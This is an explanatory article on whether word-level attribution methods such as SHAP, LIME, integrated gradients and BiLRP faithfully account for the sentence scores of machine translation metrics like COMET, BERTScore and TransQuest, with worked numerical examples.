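# Do word-level explanations of a translation metric account for its sentence score?

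## Translation metrics, highlighted words, and two ways an explanation can be good

Machine translation evaluation means judging how good a computer's translation is. Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers rely on automatic metrics, which are programs that compare a translated sentence with some other text and return a number. BLEU, for two decades the most widely used metric, counts the short runs of words that a translation shares with a reference, which is a human translation of the same source. Researchers have since built learned metrics, neural models that they train, usually on human ratings, to predict how good a translation is. Learned metrics agree with human judges better than BLEU does, but nobody can retrace their calculations by hand. Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) note in *The Inside Story* that the winner of the 2022 metrics competition at WMT, the main annual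 conference on machine translation, had ten billion parameters.

Several methods try to make a translation metric's scores easier to understand by marking the words that supposedly produced them. A user who sees a low score and one or two words shaded red will naturally take those words as the reason for the score. The words may well be mistranslated, but they did not necessarily lower the score, and many published tests check only whether they are mistranslated.

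### What goes into a metric and what comes out

A metric takes the translation, along with the source, a reference, or both, and outputs a single number for the sentence, the sentence score (many papers write "segment score"). Scoring without a reference is called quality estimation (QE).

A score means little until one knows the metric's usual range. *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Machine Translation* (Leiter, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2024) describes how one research team came to distrust BERTScore because it gave 0.74 to a nonsensical output. BERTScore's values usually fall in a narrow range, so 0.74 may be a typical score for nonsense.

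BERTScore itself, which Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) introduced in a paper of the same name, works by matching tokens. A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which a language model reads text. The model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the token and on the words around it. BERTScore then pairs every token $\hat{x}_j$ of the translation with the reference token $x_i$ whose embedding is most similar to its own, and averages these best similarities:

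$$P = \frac{1}{|\hat{x}|}\sum_{\hat{x}_j} \max_{x_i}\ \mathbf{x}_i^{\top}\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j$$

This is the precision. Matching in the other direction, from the reference to the translation, gives the recall $R$, and the usual final score is $F = 2PR/(P+R)$. BERTScore corrects a known fault of BLEU, which counts only shared words. Against the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore does not learn from human ratings, so it is not a learned metric in the strict sense, but it is a useful comparison because we can read each token's share of the precision directly from the sum.

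COMET, by Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), encodes each sentence separately. A multilingual encoder reads the source, the translation and the reference one at a time, and COMET averages the token embeddings of each into one sentence embedding: $s$, $h$ and $r$. It then assembles a long vector,

$$[\,h;\ r;\ h \odot s;\ h \odot r;\ |h-s|;\ |h-r|\,]$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two embeddings number by number and the bars take absolute differences. A small network turns this vector into the score, and training reduces the squared gap between that score and the human rating. The translation and the reference therefore meet only after the averaging, when no separate words are left to compare.

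Joint encoding combines the texts much earlier. *UniTE* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2022) joins the translation with the source, the reference or both into one sequence and runs it through the encoder. There, each token's embedding takes in information from other tokens through a mechanism called attention, which can link a translated word to its counterpart in the reference. When all three texts are present, UniTE blocks some of these links because interaction between source and translation made the scores worse. A final network computes the score from the first token's embedding. TransQuest, a QE system by Ranasinghe, Orăsan and Mitkov (2020), has the same joint design but takes only the source and the translation as input. A variant of TransQuest has two separate encoders and uses the cosine similarity of the two sentence embeddings as the score.

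### The ratings that metrics learn from

Most of the human ratings come from one of two schemes. In direct assessment, a rater reads the translation and moves a slider between worst and best. Fomicheva, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2021) used a version of it for *The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation*, a competition in explaining QE scores. Their raters saw no numbers on the slider, but they did have instructions on what each stretch of it stood for:

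| Range | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | completely incorrect |
| 11–30 | a few correct keywords, but the overall meaning is different or lost |
| 31–50 | parts of the original meaning survive |
| 51–70 | understandable, conveys the overall meaning, contains a few errors |
| 71–90 | close to the meaning of the source, only minor mistakes |
| 91–100 | perfect |

The sentence's rating is the average of the raters' scores. Some datasets first standardise each score as a z-score, its distance from the mean in standard deviations, to even out the difference between strict and lenient raters. Ranasinghe and colleagues trained TransQuest to predict averages of such z-scores, using 7,000 sentence pairs per language pair. A plain direct assessment contains no information about individual words. The rater may have had a particular mistake in mind, but the metric receives only a number.

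In the other scheme, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), experts mark each error span, a stretch of the translation that is wrong, and give it a category and a severity. The sentence's score is a weighted sum of the marked errors. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) set the weights that much later work has adopted: 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major one, 0.1 for a minor punctuation error, and 25 for a sentence too garbled to mark up. Annotators mark at most five errors per sentence, so scores run from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst).

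Take the German sentence "Sie verschob die Sitzung auf Dienstag", which means "She postponed the meeting until Tuesday". Suppose a system translates it as "She postponed the session until Thursday". An annotator marks "Thursday" as a major error and "session", a slightly off choice of word, as a minor one:

$$1 \times 5 + 1 \times 1 = 6$$

If three annotators rate the sentence and one doesn't mark "session" as an error, the final score is the average of 6, 6 and 5, about 5.67. The MQM standard instead recommends a weight of 10 for a major error, which would turn each 6 into 11. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 and chose 5 because it best balanced a stable ranking of translation systems with the ability to tell them apart.

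A human MQM score can therefore be divided exactly among the words that account for it. Here, "Thursday" accounts for 5 points and "session" for 1. A COMET model trained on MQM scores receives only the total of 6, without the two spans behind it. Training favours any internal computation that predicts this total well, so the model's own score need not break down the same way.

### Turning a score back into words

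An attribution is a number that a method assigns to each token to express its importance for, or contribution to, the sentence score. The tokens with the highest attributions become the highlights. The common methods belong to four families:

- Gradient methods compute how strongly the score responds to a tiny change in the token's embedding.
- Attention methods take the weight that the encoder's attention places on the token.
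- Perturbation methods remove or mask words, run the metric again and record how the score moves.
- Embedding-similarity methods look up the token's closest match in the source or the reference and treat a poor match as a sign of error.

Mixtures exist too. Rei and colleagues, for instance, test one that multiplies attention weights by the size of a gradient.

"Importance" and "contribution" mean different things, though the literature often treats them as the same. LIME, a popular perturbation method, repeatedly deletes random words and fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores. Its attributions have a sign, and a negative one means that the word lowers the score. The size of a gradient has no sign, so it shows that the score is sensitive to a word but not in which direction. Since a high score means a good translation, errors should get low LIME values, and the Eval4NLP organisers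 had to flip LIME's output before comparing it with human marks. A few methods also guarantee additivity, meaning that the attributions sum to the score minus a baseline score. Attention weights and gradient sizes don't have this guarantee.

### Faithful or merely plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it represents the process that produced the model's output. Researchers had often treated the two as the same. For translation metrics, plausibility in practice has come to mean agreement with the errors that human annotators mark.

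An invented metric shows that a plausible explanation need not be faithful, and vice versa. The metric starts every translation at 1 and subtracts 0.3 for each occurrence of "the", so "She postponed the session until Thursday" scores 0.7. The correct day is Tuesday, so a translator would find an explanation that highlights "Thursday" plausible. But that explanation is unfaithful, because changing the word to "Tuesday" leaves the score at 0.7. An explanation that highlights "the" is faithful, because deleting the word raises the score to 1, but a translator would find it implausible because the word is correct.

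With a real metric, nobody can look up the rule, and the explanation alone will not reveal it. Leiter and colleagues give the example of "Things became complicated" mistranslated into German as "Die Dinge bekamen kompliziert", where the verb means "received". A metric scores the translation 0.8. One explanation is that the verb is wrong but a reader can still guess the meaning. Another is that the score is 0.8 because the words "Die Dinge" have eight letters. The first is far more sensible, but the metric could still be counting letters. It is easy to imagine milder versions in practice. Longer sentences have more room for errors, so a network could lower its scores for length and still agree fairly well with human raters.

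How much faithfulness matters depends on how the explanation is used. Someone correcting a translation needs to know where the errors are, so a plausible highlight from a metric that scores translations well is good enough, even if it isn't faithful. For a developer who wants to know why a metric misjudged a sentence, Leiter and colleagues require some degree of faithfulness. They warn that plausibility can do harm here, since a sensible-looking highlight may persuade the developer that a faulty metric works.

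Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither human judgement of an explanation nor human-made answer keys should play any part in measuring its faithfulness. People cannot tell by looking whether an explanation is faithful, because if they already understood the model they would not need one. Answer keys record what a model should have done, but an explanation also has to work for the model's mistakes. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. In their thought experiment, a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users who trust the nicer-looking highlights would make better decisions with this system, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

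They also regard perfect faithfulness as out of reach, because an explanation simplifies the model and so will diverge from it on some inputs. A more sensible question is how faithful a method is for a given model and kind of input. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, researchers who treat highlights as faithful explanations assume that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently of the rest. Translation fits that assumption badly, because whether a word is an error depends on the source. "Thursday", for example, is wrong if the source has "Dienstag" (Tuesday). Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras (2021), in *Translation Error Detection as Rationale Extraction*, stress that this dependence on context sets QE apart from ordinary text classification, where single words or phrases are often enough to identify the class.

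### What to check an explanation against

Without human marks, a test of faithfulness needs another standard. *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (Leiter, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2022) sorts existing tests by whether their ground truth is known, inferred or unknown.

The ground truth for an attribution is known when the model is simple enough to read. In a linear regression, each input's contribution is its value times its weight, and a faithful attribution has to match that product. The ground truth is also known for the invented metric that subtracts 0.3 per "the" and for the human MQM sum, but not for learned metrics.

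A ground truth for explanations can be inferred when a model is so accurate that it could hardly work in any other way. Leiter and colleagues give the example of a network that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural and is right more than 99% of the time. The researchers who tested it inferred that it must be using the subject of the sentence, so they expected a good explanation to point there. The same kind of inference is much weaker for translation metrics. Fomicheva and colleagues hypothesize that a QE model that predicts human ratings well must be responding to errors. But the QE models in their experiments correlated with human ratings at 0.84 for Romanian–English and 0.66 for Estonian–English, where 1 is perfect agreement, which leaves plenty of room for the models to respond to other things as well.

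When the ground truth is unknown, the tester treats the highlights as a prediction about the model and checks it, for example by removing the words with the highest attributions and measuring how much the output changes (a deletion test). Leiter and colleagues call this a looser notion of faithfulness because it compares the explanation with the model's behaviour and doesn't examine the inner process. This is usually the only kind of test available for learned translation metrics.

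### Scoring highlights against human marks

Most published figures on highlights come from comparing them with words that people marked. For Eval4NLP, up to four annotators rated each translation and marked the words that explained their rating, and a majority vote decided each word's label. One translation from Romanian read "Serbian troops started pursuing Austria on 20 August in withdrawal", although the Serbs were pursuing the retreating Austrians. All three annotators marked "withdrawal", two marked "Austria" and "in", and one marked "20" and "August". The vote therefore labelled "Austria", "in" and "withdrawal" as errors and every other word as correct.

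Three measures then compare the attributions with these yes-or-no labels. The mistranslated German sentence can serve again, with invented attributions:

| Word | Human label | Attribution | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| She | correct | 0.05 | 5 |
| postponed | correct | 0.30 | 2 |
| the | correct | 0.02 | 6 |
| session | error | 0.20 | 3 |
| until | correct | 0.10 | 4 |
| Thursday | error | 0.60 | 1 |

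Recall@K is the share of a sentence's errors that are among the K words with the highest attributions, where K is the number of errors in the sentence. Here K is 2, and the top two words, "Thursday" and "postponed", include one of the two errors, so Recall@2 is 1/2 = 0.5.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen error has a higher attribution than a randomly chosen correct word. Two errors and four correct words make eight pairs. "Thursday" has a higher attribution than all four correct words, and "session" has a higher attribution than all of them except "postponed", so AUC is 7/8 = 0.875. Random attributions give about 0.5.

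AUC can look too favourable when errors are rare, so researchers also report average precision. To calculate it, they go down the ranking, work out at each error what share of the words so far are errors, and average those shares. "Thursday" comes first, with a share of 1/1, and "session" comes third, with a share of 2/3, so the average precision is about 0.83.

Recall@K and average precision depend heavily on the share of words that are wrong. In the Eval4NLP results, random attributions on the translated words reached a Recall@K of 0.17 to 0.25. On the Nepalese–English data of Fomicheva and colleagues, where about two words in three were labelled as errors, random attributions reached 0.68. A Recall@K of 0.7 would therefore be far above chance in the first case but barely above it in the second.

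None of the three measures is defined for a sentence whose words are all correct or all wrong, so researchers leave such sentences out. In the Romanian–English part of Eval4NLP, 335 of the 1,000 sentences had a perfect rating and no marks. These tests therefore don't address what a highlight should show when the translation is good. The labels also don't record how severe an error is. "Session" and "Thursday" count the same in the calculations above, though one is a 1-point error in MQM and the other a 5-point error.

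The larger limitation is that each measure is calculated only from human labels and attributions, without using the metric or its sentence score. For the earlier metric that subtracts 0.3 for each "the", a method that highlights "Thursday" and "session" gets a perfect 1 on all three measures, although neither word affects the score. A method that correctly gives "the" an attribution of 0.3 and every other word 0 gets an AUC of 0.375 (counting ties as half), which is worse than chance. High figures therefore show that an explanation is plausible, but not whether it is faithful. Low figures are ambiguous, because the explanation may be wrong or the metric may really respond to the wrong words.

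The Eval4NLP organisers said their test set was meant to assess plausibility. They also hoped the task would help explain how evaluation systems arrive at their predictions, but agreement with human marks is not enough for that. A year later, Leiter and colleagues, some of whom had organised the task, wrote that its setup does not guarantee that the word-level scores reflect the sentence score. Their 2024 survey of explainable translation metrics still listed the lack of specific faithfulness tests as a limitation of every word-attribution approach it covered.

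## Attributions that add up to the score

Unlike agreement with human marks, additivity involves the sentence score itself. The attributions must sum to the score minus the baseline score:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

Here $f$ is the metric, $x$ is the translation with $n$ tokens, $\phi_i$ is the attribution of token $i$, and $x'$ is the baseline, an empty or neutral input that replaces the translation. The source and reference stay the same. If the translation scores 0.60 and the baseline scores 0.20, the attributions must sum to 0.40.

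This property is also called completeness, efficiency or local accuracy. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call it clearly desirable when people use a network's output as a number and not just to pick a label. People use translation metrics this way. Additivity also makes a learned metric look like a human MQM score, which is a sum over marked errors. This resemblance can mislead, because many different sets of attributions add up to the same score.

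### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treats the parts of an input as the players and the model's output as the payoff. For a translation metric, the players are the words and the payoff is the sentence score.

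The calculation starts with every word absent and puts the words back one at a time, recording how much each one changes the score. A word's effect can depend on which words are already there, so the Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the set of all words, and $v(S)$ is the score when only the words in $S$ are present. The fraction is the share of orderings of $N$ in which exactly the words in $S$ come before word $i$.

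Take a translation of two words, A and B, and a metric that gives these scores:

| Words present | Score |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.20 |
| A alone | 0.50 |
| B alone | 0.40 |
| both | 0.60 |

If A is added first, it raises the score by 0.30, and B then raises it by 0.10. If B is added first, it raises the score by 0.20, and A then raises it by another 0.20. Averaged over the two orders, A contributes 0.25 and B contributes 0.15. These add up to 0.40, the difference between the scores of the empty sentence (0.20) and the full one (0.60). The averages add up to this difference for any metric, because the steps in every order go from the empty sentence to the full one and so have the same total.

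Deleting one word at a time gives different numbers. The score drops from 0.60 to 0.40 without A and to 0.50 without B, so the effects are 0.20 and 0.10, which sum to only 0.30. The words' contributions partly overlap, so each adds less to the score when the other is present. Both pairs of numbers are correct. Someone who wants to know the effect of removing B from the finished sentence should use 0.10, even though that pair does not add up to the score.

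Computing exact Shapley values requires running the metric on every subset of a sentence's words. A sentence of $n$ words has $2^n$ subsets, so 7 words take 128 runs and 20 words take over a million. In practice, software estimates the values, for example by sampling a few random orders. The values from each order add up to the correct total, so the estimates do too, however few orders are sampled. After one order, A might have 0.30 and B 0.10, which add up correctly even though they are poor estimates.

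Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee propose as a faster estimate, fits a linear model to the scores of partial sentences. It gives infinite weight to the empty and the full sentence, so the fitted model must reproduce both scores. In the example, the two attributions must sum to 0.40 and be as close as possible to what each word adds on its own, 0.30 and 0.20. The best fit subtracts 0.05 from each, giving 0.25 and 0.15. Here too the sum is correct by construction, so it is not evidence that the individual estimates are accurate.

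LIME fits the same kind of linear model but weights the partial sentences by rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee show that its usual settings do not recover the Shapley values, so the sum can be wrong. For example, if LIME's random deletions never produce the empty sentence, a linear model can match the other three scores exactly with 0.20 for A, 0.10 for B and a starting value of 0.30, even though the metric's real score for the empty sentence is 0.20.

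### One sum, many possible splits

Additivity is a single equation with as many unknowns as there are words. In the example, 0.20 for each word satisfies it, and so does 1.00 for A and −0.60 for B. One could even subtract the baseline from the score and divide the difference equally between the words, without examining how the metric treats either one. A correct sum is therefore not enough for faithfulness. It isn't strictly necessary either, since the deletion effects of 0.20 and 0.10 accurately describe the metric but don't add up to 0.40.

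Lundberg and Lee narrow the choice by proving that only the Shapley values combine a correct sum with two further properties. The first is that absent inputs receive zero attribution. The second, consistency, is that if a model changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before, whatever other words are present, the word's attribution must not fall. But the proof takes the scores of partial sentences as given, so someone must first decide what it means for a word to be absent.

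How much this matters depends on the metric, and it hardly matters for the invented one that subtracts 0.3 for each "the". Adding "the" lowers the score by 0.3 whatever order the words are added in, so its Shapley value is −0.3 and every other word gets 0. Deletion gives the same values. Sensible methods agree when a metric is a sum over words. They start to diverge when words interact, as they normally do in a network that processes each word in the context of its neighbours.

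The baseline alone can change the picture. Suppose the metric gives the empty sentence 0.35 instead of 0.20 and all other scores stay the same:

| Score of the empty sentence | Value of A | Value of B | Sum | Score minus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.35 | 0.175 | 0.075 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.55 | 0.075 | −0.025 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The attributions add up in all three rows. The metric treats the actual translation the same way in each, and deleting B always lowers the score by 0.10. Yet B's attribution changes from clearly positive to slightly negative, which a display might well colour red. In this example, only the empty sentence's score changes, so both words' attributions fall by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. With a real metric, a different stand-in for missing words would change the scores of all the partial sentences, and could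 change the ranking too.

There is no natural stand-in for a removed word. Lundberg and Lee define the score of a partial input as the average score over all inputs that share its remaining parts. That is hard to compute, so they approximate it by treating the parts as independent, although words in a sentence are not. Software for text often inserts a filler string instead. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that mixtures of input and baseline may be unlike anything the network saw in training, and they suspect that this distorts the attributions.

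Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and propose a checklist so that authors state the assumptions they make. They also cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

A wrong word in a translation can also get a positive attribution. Suppose a metric gives "She postponed the session until Thursday" a score of 0.60, when the correct day is Tuesday. The score is 0.50 without the last word and 0.90 with "Tuesday", so "Thursday" adds 0.10 compared with a gap but lowers the score by 0.30 compared with the right word. It may be reasonable for a metric to score a sentence with the wrong day above one that breaks off after "until". But SHAP with an empty baseline compares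 words only with their absence, so a positive value doesn't mean that the metric failed to penalize the mistake.

### Integrated gradients

SHAP runs the metric on partial sentences. Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, looks inside the network instead and uses the score's gradient for each number in the token embeddings:

$$\phi_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

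In this formula $x_i$ is one number in one embedding. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline ($\alpha=0$) to the real input ($\alpha=1$), averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies that average by the change in $x_i$. A token's attribution is the sum of the results for all the numbers in its embedding. The attributions sum to $f(x)-f(x')$ by the fundamental theorem of calculus, because adding up the slopes along a path gives the difference in height between its ends.

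The recommended baseline for text is a set of all-zero embeddings, which no real sentence has. Sundararajan and colleagues justify this choice by observing that training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings, so a zero embedding represents the least important word possible.

A one-variable example shows why the method needs the whole path. Let $f(x)=1-\max(0,\,1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 between $x=0$ and $x=1$ and is flat after that. From a baseline of 0 to an input of 2, the output rises by 1, but the gradient at the input is 0, so a plain gradient attributes nothing to $x$. Along the path, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives the correct attribution of 1.

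A computer approximates the integral with a finite number of steps, which introduces an error. With five steps, the slopes in the example are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4, which gives an attribution of 0.8, or 0.2 too low. With 25 steps, the attribution is 0.96. For the networks they tried, Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed between 20 and 300 steps to come within 5% of the correct sum. They needed 100 to 1,000 steps when they traced a translation system's output words back to source words, because the system was highly nonlinear. They advise developers to compare the sum with the actual difference in output and to add steps if the two don't match. For this method, the sum is a check on the arithmetic, though errors on different tokens can cancel out.

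Even exact integrated gradients can differ from exact Shapley values. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1,x_2)$, which is like a metric that counts only the worse of two words. The baseline is 0 for both and the input is $x_1=1$, $x_2=3$. Integrated gradients assign the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, because it is always the smaller number on the straight path from the baseline to the input. The Shapley values are 0.5 each, because the minimum stays at 0 until both numbers have been raised. Both attributions sum to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one over the other is somewhat subjective.

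Integrated gradients was introduced with the claim that it was the only method of its kind with certain desirable properties. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others have since found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and they supply new proofs. One of these proofs uniquely identifies integrated gradients by four conditions, only one of which is that the attributions have the correct sum.

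### Attributions with a different sum

Gradient sizes are never negative, so they cannot add up to the difference when a translation scores below the baseline. In the flat example above, the gradient's size is 0 although the output has risen by 1.

The attention weights that one token gives to all the tokens it attends to always total 1, however good or bad the translation is, so their sum does not reflect the sentence score. Sundararajan and colleagues also object that attention is only one of the routes by which a token can influence the output.

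Whether embedding similarities add up to the sentence score depends on the metric. BERTScore's precision is the average of each token's best similarity, so it can be split exactly into one share per token. If three tokens have best similarities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, the precision is 0.8, and the tokens contribute 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. These shares are faithful to the formula, but they don't predict how the score changes when a token is removed. Removing the third token would raise the precision to 0.9 if the other embeddings stayed the same, even though that token's share is positive.

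The final BERTScore is harder to divide because recall consists of shares that belong to the reference tokens, and the formula that combines precision and recall is not a sum. Dividing its result therefore requires an extra rule. COMET's formula doesn't use token similarities. They may still point to mistranslated words, but there is no reason to expect them to add up to COMET's score.

### Explaining the translation and the reference together

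Leiter and colleagues warn against using additive methods such as SHAP and LIME to explain the translation and the reference at the same time. When the reference stays fixed, as it has so far, the baseline is an empty translation next to a full reference, which should score low. When both texts are explained, the baseline is two empty texts, and the metric probably gives them a high score because they are identical.

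An example with one word on each side shows the consequences. The translation and the reference both consist of the word "Tuesday", and an invented metric gives these scores:

| Translation | Reference | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | Tuesday | 0.90 |
| empty | empty | 0.90 |
| Tuesday | empty | 0.30 |
| empty | Tuesday | 0.10 |

With the reference fixed, the translated word gets 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80, which is sensible for a perfect match. When both words receive attributions, these have to sum to 0.90 − 0.90 = 0. The translated word changes the score by −0.60 if it is added first and by +0.80 if it is added second, so it gets the average, +0.10. The reference word changes the score by −0.80 or +0.60, so it gets −0.10. The two identical words have attributions with opposite signs, as Leiter and colleagues predicted, and those attributions barely reflect the match that produced the high score.

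Methods that change one word at a time and keep everything else fixed avoid this problem. Additive methods can avoid it by holding the source and reference fixed and explaining only the translation. The attributions then show how the translation's words affect the score against this particular reference, but not how the reference itself affects it.

### Splitting a similarity over pairs of words

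Another answer is to give the credit to pairs. If a metric rewards "Tuesday" because the reference also has "Tuesday", the natural unit is the pair and not either word alone. For the simplest two-encoder models this division is exact. Suppose each text's embedding is the average of its token embeddings, $h_i$ for the $n$ tokens of one text and $r_j$ for the $m$ tokens of the other, and the score is the dot product of the two averages, which multiplies them number by number and adds up the results. Then

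$$h\cdot r=\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} h_i\cdot r_j$$

and every pair of tokens has its own share. The drawback is that these token embeddings come from the encoder's last layer, where each one already contains information from the whole sentence. To get back to the words themselves, a method has to go through the encoder.

Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, do so by extending integrated gradients to two inputs. (A Siamese encoder applies the same network to both texts.) With texts $a$ and $b$ and baselines $a'$ and $b'$, their starting point is

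$$f(a,b)-f(a,b')-f(a',b)+f(a',b')=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}$$

The left side is the part of the score that the two texts produce jointly, after subtracting what each produces when paired with a blank text. Because the score is a dot product, the right side splits into two factors, one per text. Each factor is an average of gradients along a straight path. Summing over the embedding dimensions gives a table with one number for each pair of tokens.

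For the table to sum to the score itself, the three terms with a baseline must be zero, and in ordinary models they aren't. Möller and colleagues therefore change the model. They use a row of padding tokens (blanks) as the baseline and shift all embeddings so that the baseline's embedding is exactly zero. Cosine similarity is undefined for a zero vector, so they replace it with the dot product, then fine-tune the model to adapt it to both changes. On a sentence-similarity benchmark, their best adjusted model reached a rank correlation with human ratings of 85.9 (on a scale to 100), against 87.6 for its unadjusted counterpart. The loss is small, but the exact explanation applies only to the adjusted model. The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) describes a later version that works on unmodified models and gives approximate attributions, which correlate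 with the exact ones.

The numerical error depends on how far back through the model the method goes. For the same model, the sum of the attributions to layer 9 differed from the score by about 0.005 with 50 steps. Layer 7 took 1,000 steps to reach an error of 0.002, and for the layers closest to the words, the error had not begun to settle at 2,500 steps. A different model of the same depth had an error of about 0.01 for the input words.

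Möller and colleagues' own results show that they go too far in calling their attributions provably correct and faithful because the sum equals the score. In one example, the word "poorly" reverses the meaning of a sentence. It counts against the similarity in the attributions to layers 7 and 11, as one would hope, but this negative contribution is completely absent from the attributions to the output layer. Each version is a valid division of the same score, so a reader's idea of what "poorly" did would depend on which version they saw.

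The exact sum is also lost when a display highlights only a few words. On average, the top 5% of token pairs accounted for 77% of the score, but the standard deviation was 133 percentage points because large positive and negative shares offset each other. Möller and colleagues had to include at least 78% of all pairs to bring the standard deviation below 5 points.

BiLRP produces the same kind of table by a different method. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*. It starts from the final similarity and works backward through the network. At each layer, it divides each unit's amount among the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. It does this separately for each number in the two embeddings, then multiplies the results for the two texts and adds up the products. Eberle and colleagues prove that the pair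 values sum to the similarity for networks made of rectifier units (which set negative values to zero) without biases, the constants a network adds regardless of its input.

The encoders in translation metrics are transformers, which do not meet these conditions. Attention and normalisation both prevent the attributions from adding up to the score. Vasileiou and Eberle (2024), in *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, largely fix this by treating the attention weights and the normalising factors as constants during the backward pass. The biases still leave a remainder, because they do not belong to any word.

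They also ran a stronger test than checking that the attributions add up to the score. They trained a model to count the nouns that two sentences share, so it was clear which token pairs should matter. On new sentences, the model's counts had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the true counts, so it had probably learned to use those pairs. BiLRP's table agreed with the expected one at 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match. A table of plain token similarities reached only 0.67 because it linked identical words of every kind, not just nouns. Highlights based on embedding similarity can therefore be misleading, since two tokens can be very similar without affecting the score.

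### What COMET's regression layers would require

COMET has separate encoders, as these methods assume, but it computes its score with a small regression network instead of a dot product. The network's input combines embeddings, their products and their absolute differences. With the source and the reference fixed, attributions to individual words of the translation can still add up to the score, though attributing it to pairs of words is harder. For individual words, SHAP only requires running the metric, so Leiter and colleagues could use it even on BLEU, and integrated gradients only require gradients.

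A decomposition into word pairs would have to start one stage later, at the score, and first divide it among the entries of the vector that goes into the regression network. This step needs its own baseline and a method that works for nonlinear networks. How each entry's share is then split depends on the entry. When an entry is the product of a number from the translation and one from the reference, its share can be split over pairs of words, as in a dot product. The share of an entry that comes from the translation alone can only go to single words. If the source is also allowed to vary, the regression network may combine all three texts, which a table of pairs cannot represent.

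Möller and colleagues' equation would partly help. As they note, it holds for any model with two inputs, and only the split into two factors needs the dot product. Without that split, one has to compute second derivatives over a grid of mixtures of the two texts, so 100 steps per text require 10,000 points. The terms with a baseline would not vanish either, because nothing makes COMET's regression network output zero for a blank input. They would have to appear in the explanation as the part of the score that no pair accounts for.

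The absolute differences cause a subtler problem. Take $f(x,y)=|x-y|$ with both inputs at 1 and both baselines at 0. The left side of the equation is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. But the function is two flat slopes that meet in a crease, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except on the crease, where it is undefined. Software that adds up second derivatives would report 0 and miss the joint effect. COMET would need a special rule for these entries, and different rules could produce different tables with the same sum.

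### BMX: from attributions back to a score

MQM derives a sentence score from marks on words, and Leiter, Nguyen and Eger (2022), in *BMX*, try the same with attributions: they explain a metric's score, combine the attributions into a new score, and mix it with the old one in the hope of a better metric. The combination uses a power mean,

$$M_p=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}e_k^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

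where $e_1,\dots,e_n$ are the attributions. With $p=1$ this is the ordinary average. A large $p$ moves the result towards the highest attribution, and a strongly negative $p$ moves it towards the lowest, so that one bad word can dominate. The new metric is

$$s_1=w\,s_0+(1-w)\,M_p$$

with the original score $s_0$ and a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. Power means require positive numbers. If any attribution is negative, BMX adds the size of the most negative one to all of them, and it always adds a tiny constant.

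The attributions come from LIME, SHAP or erasure, which deletes one token at a time. LIME and SHAP replace missing words with the string "UNKWORDZ", and SHAP is exact only for sentences of up to seven tokens. To choose $p$ and $w$ for translation, Leiter and colleagues tried 3,000 combinations on three older datasets with human ratings. For each metric and explainer, they took the medians of the values that gave any improvement. They then tested these settings on two other datasets: WMT22, with direct assessments for six language pairs, and a set of MQM ratings for English–German and Chinese–English. The metrics were a multilingual BERTScore, the cosine similarity of two sentence embeddings (XLMR-SBERT), TransQuest and a COMET model. All four compare the translation directly with the source.

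The gains for translation were small. The table shows average rank correlations with human ratings of single segments, Spearman's for WMT22 and Kendall's for MQM:

| Metric | WMT22, original | WMT22, with BMX | MQM, original | MQM, with BMX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERTScore | 0.292 | 0.299 (SHAP) | 0.155 | 0.174 (LIME) |
| XLMR-SBERT | 0.264 | 0.267 (SHAP) | 0.099 | 0.106 (LIME) |
| TransQuest | 0.416 | 0.414 (LIME) | 0.242 | 0.247 (LIME) |
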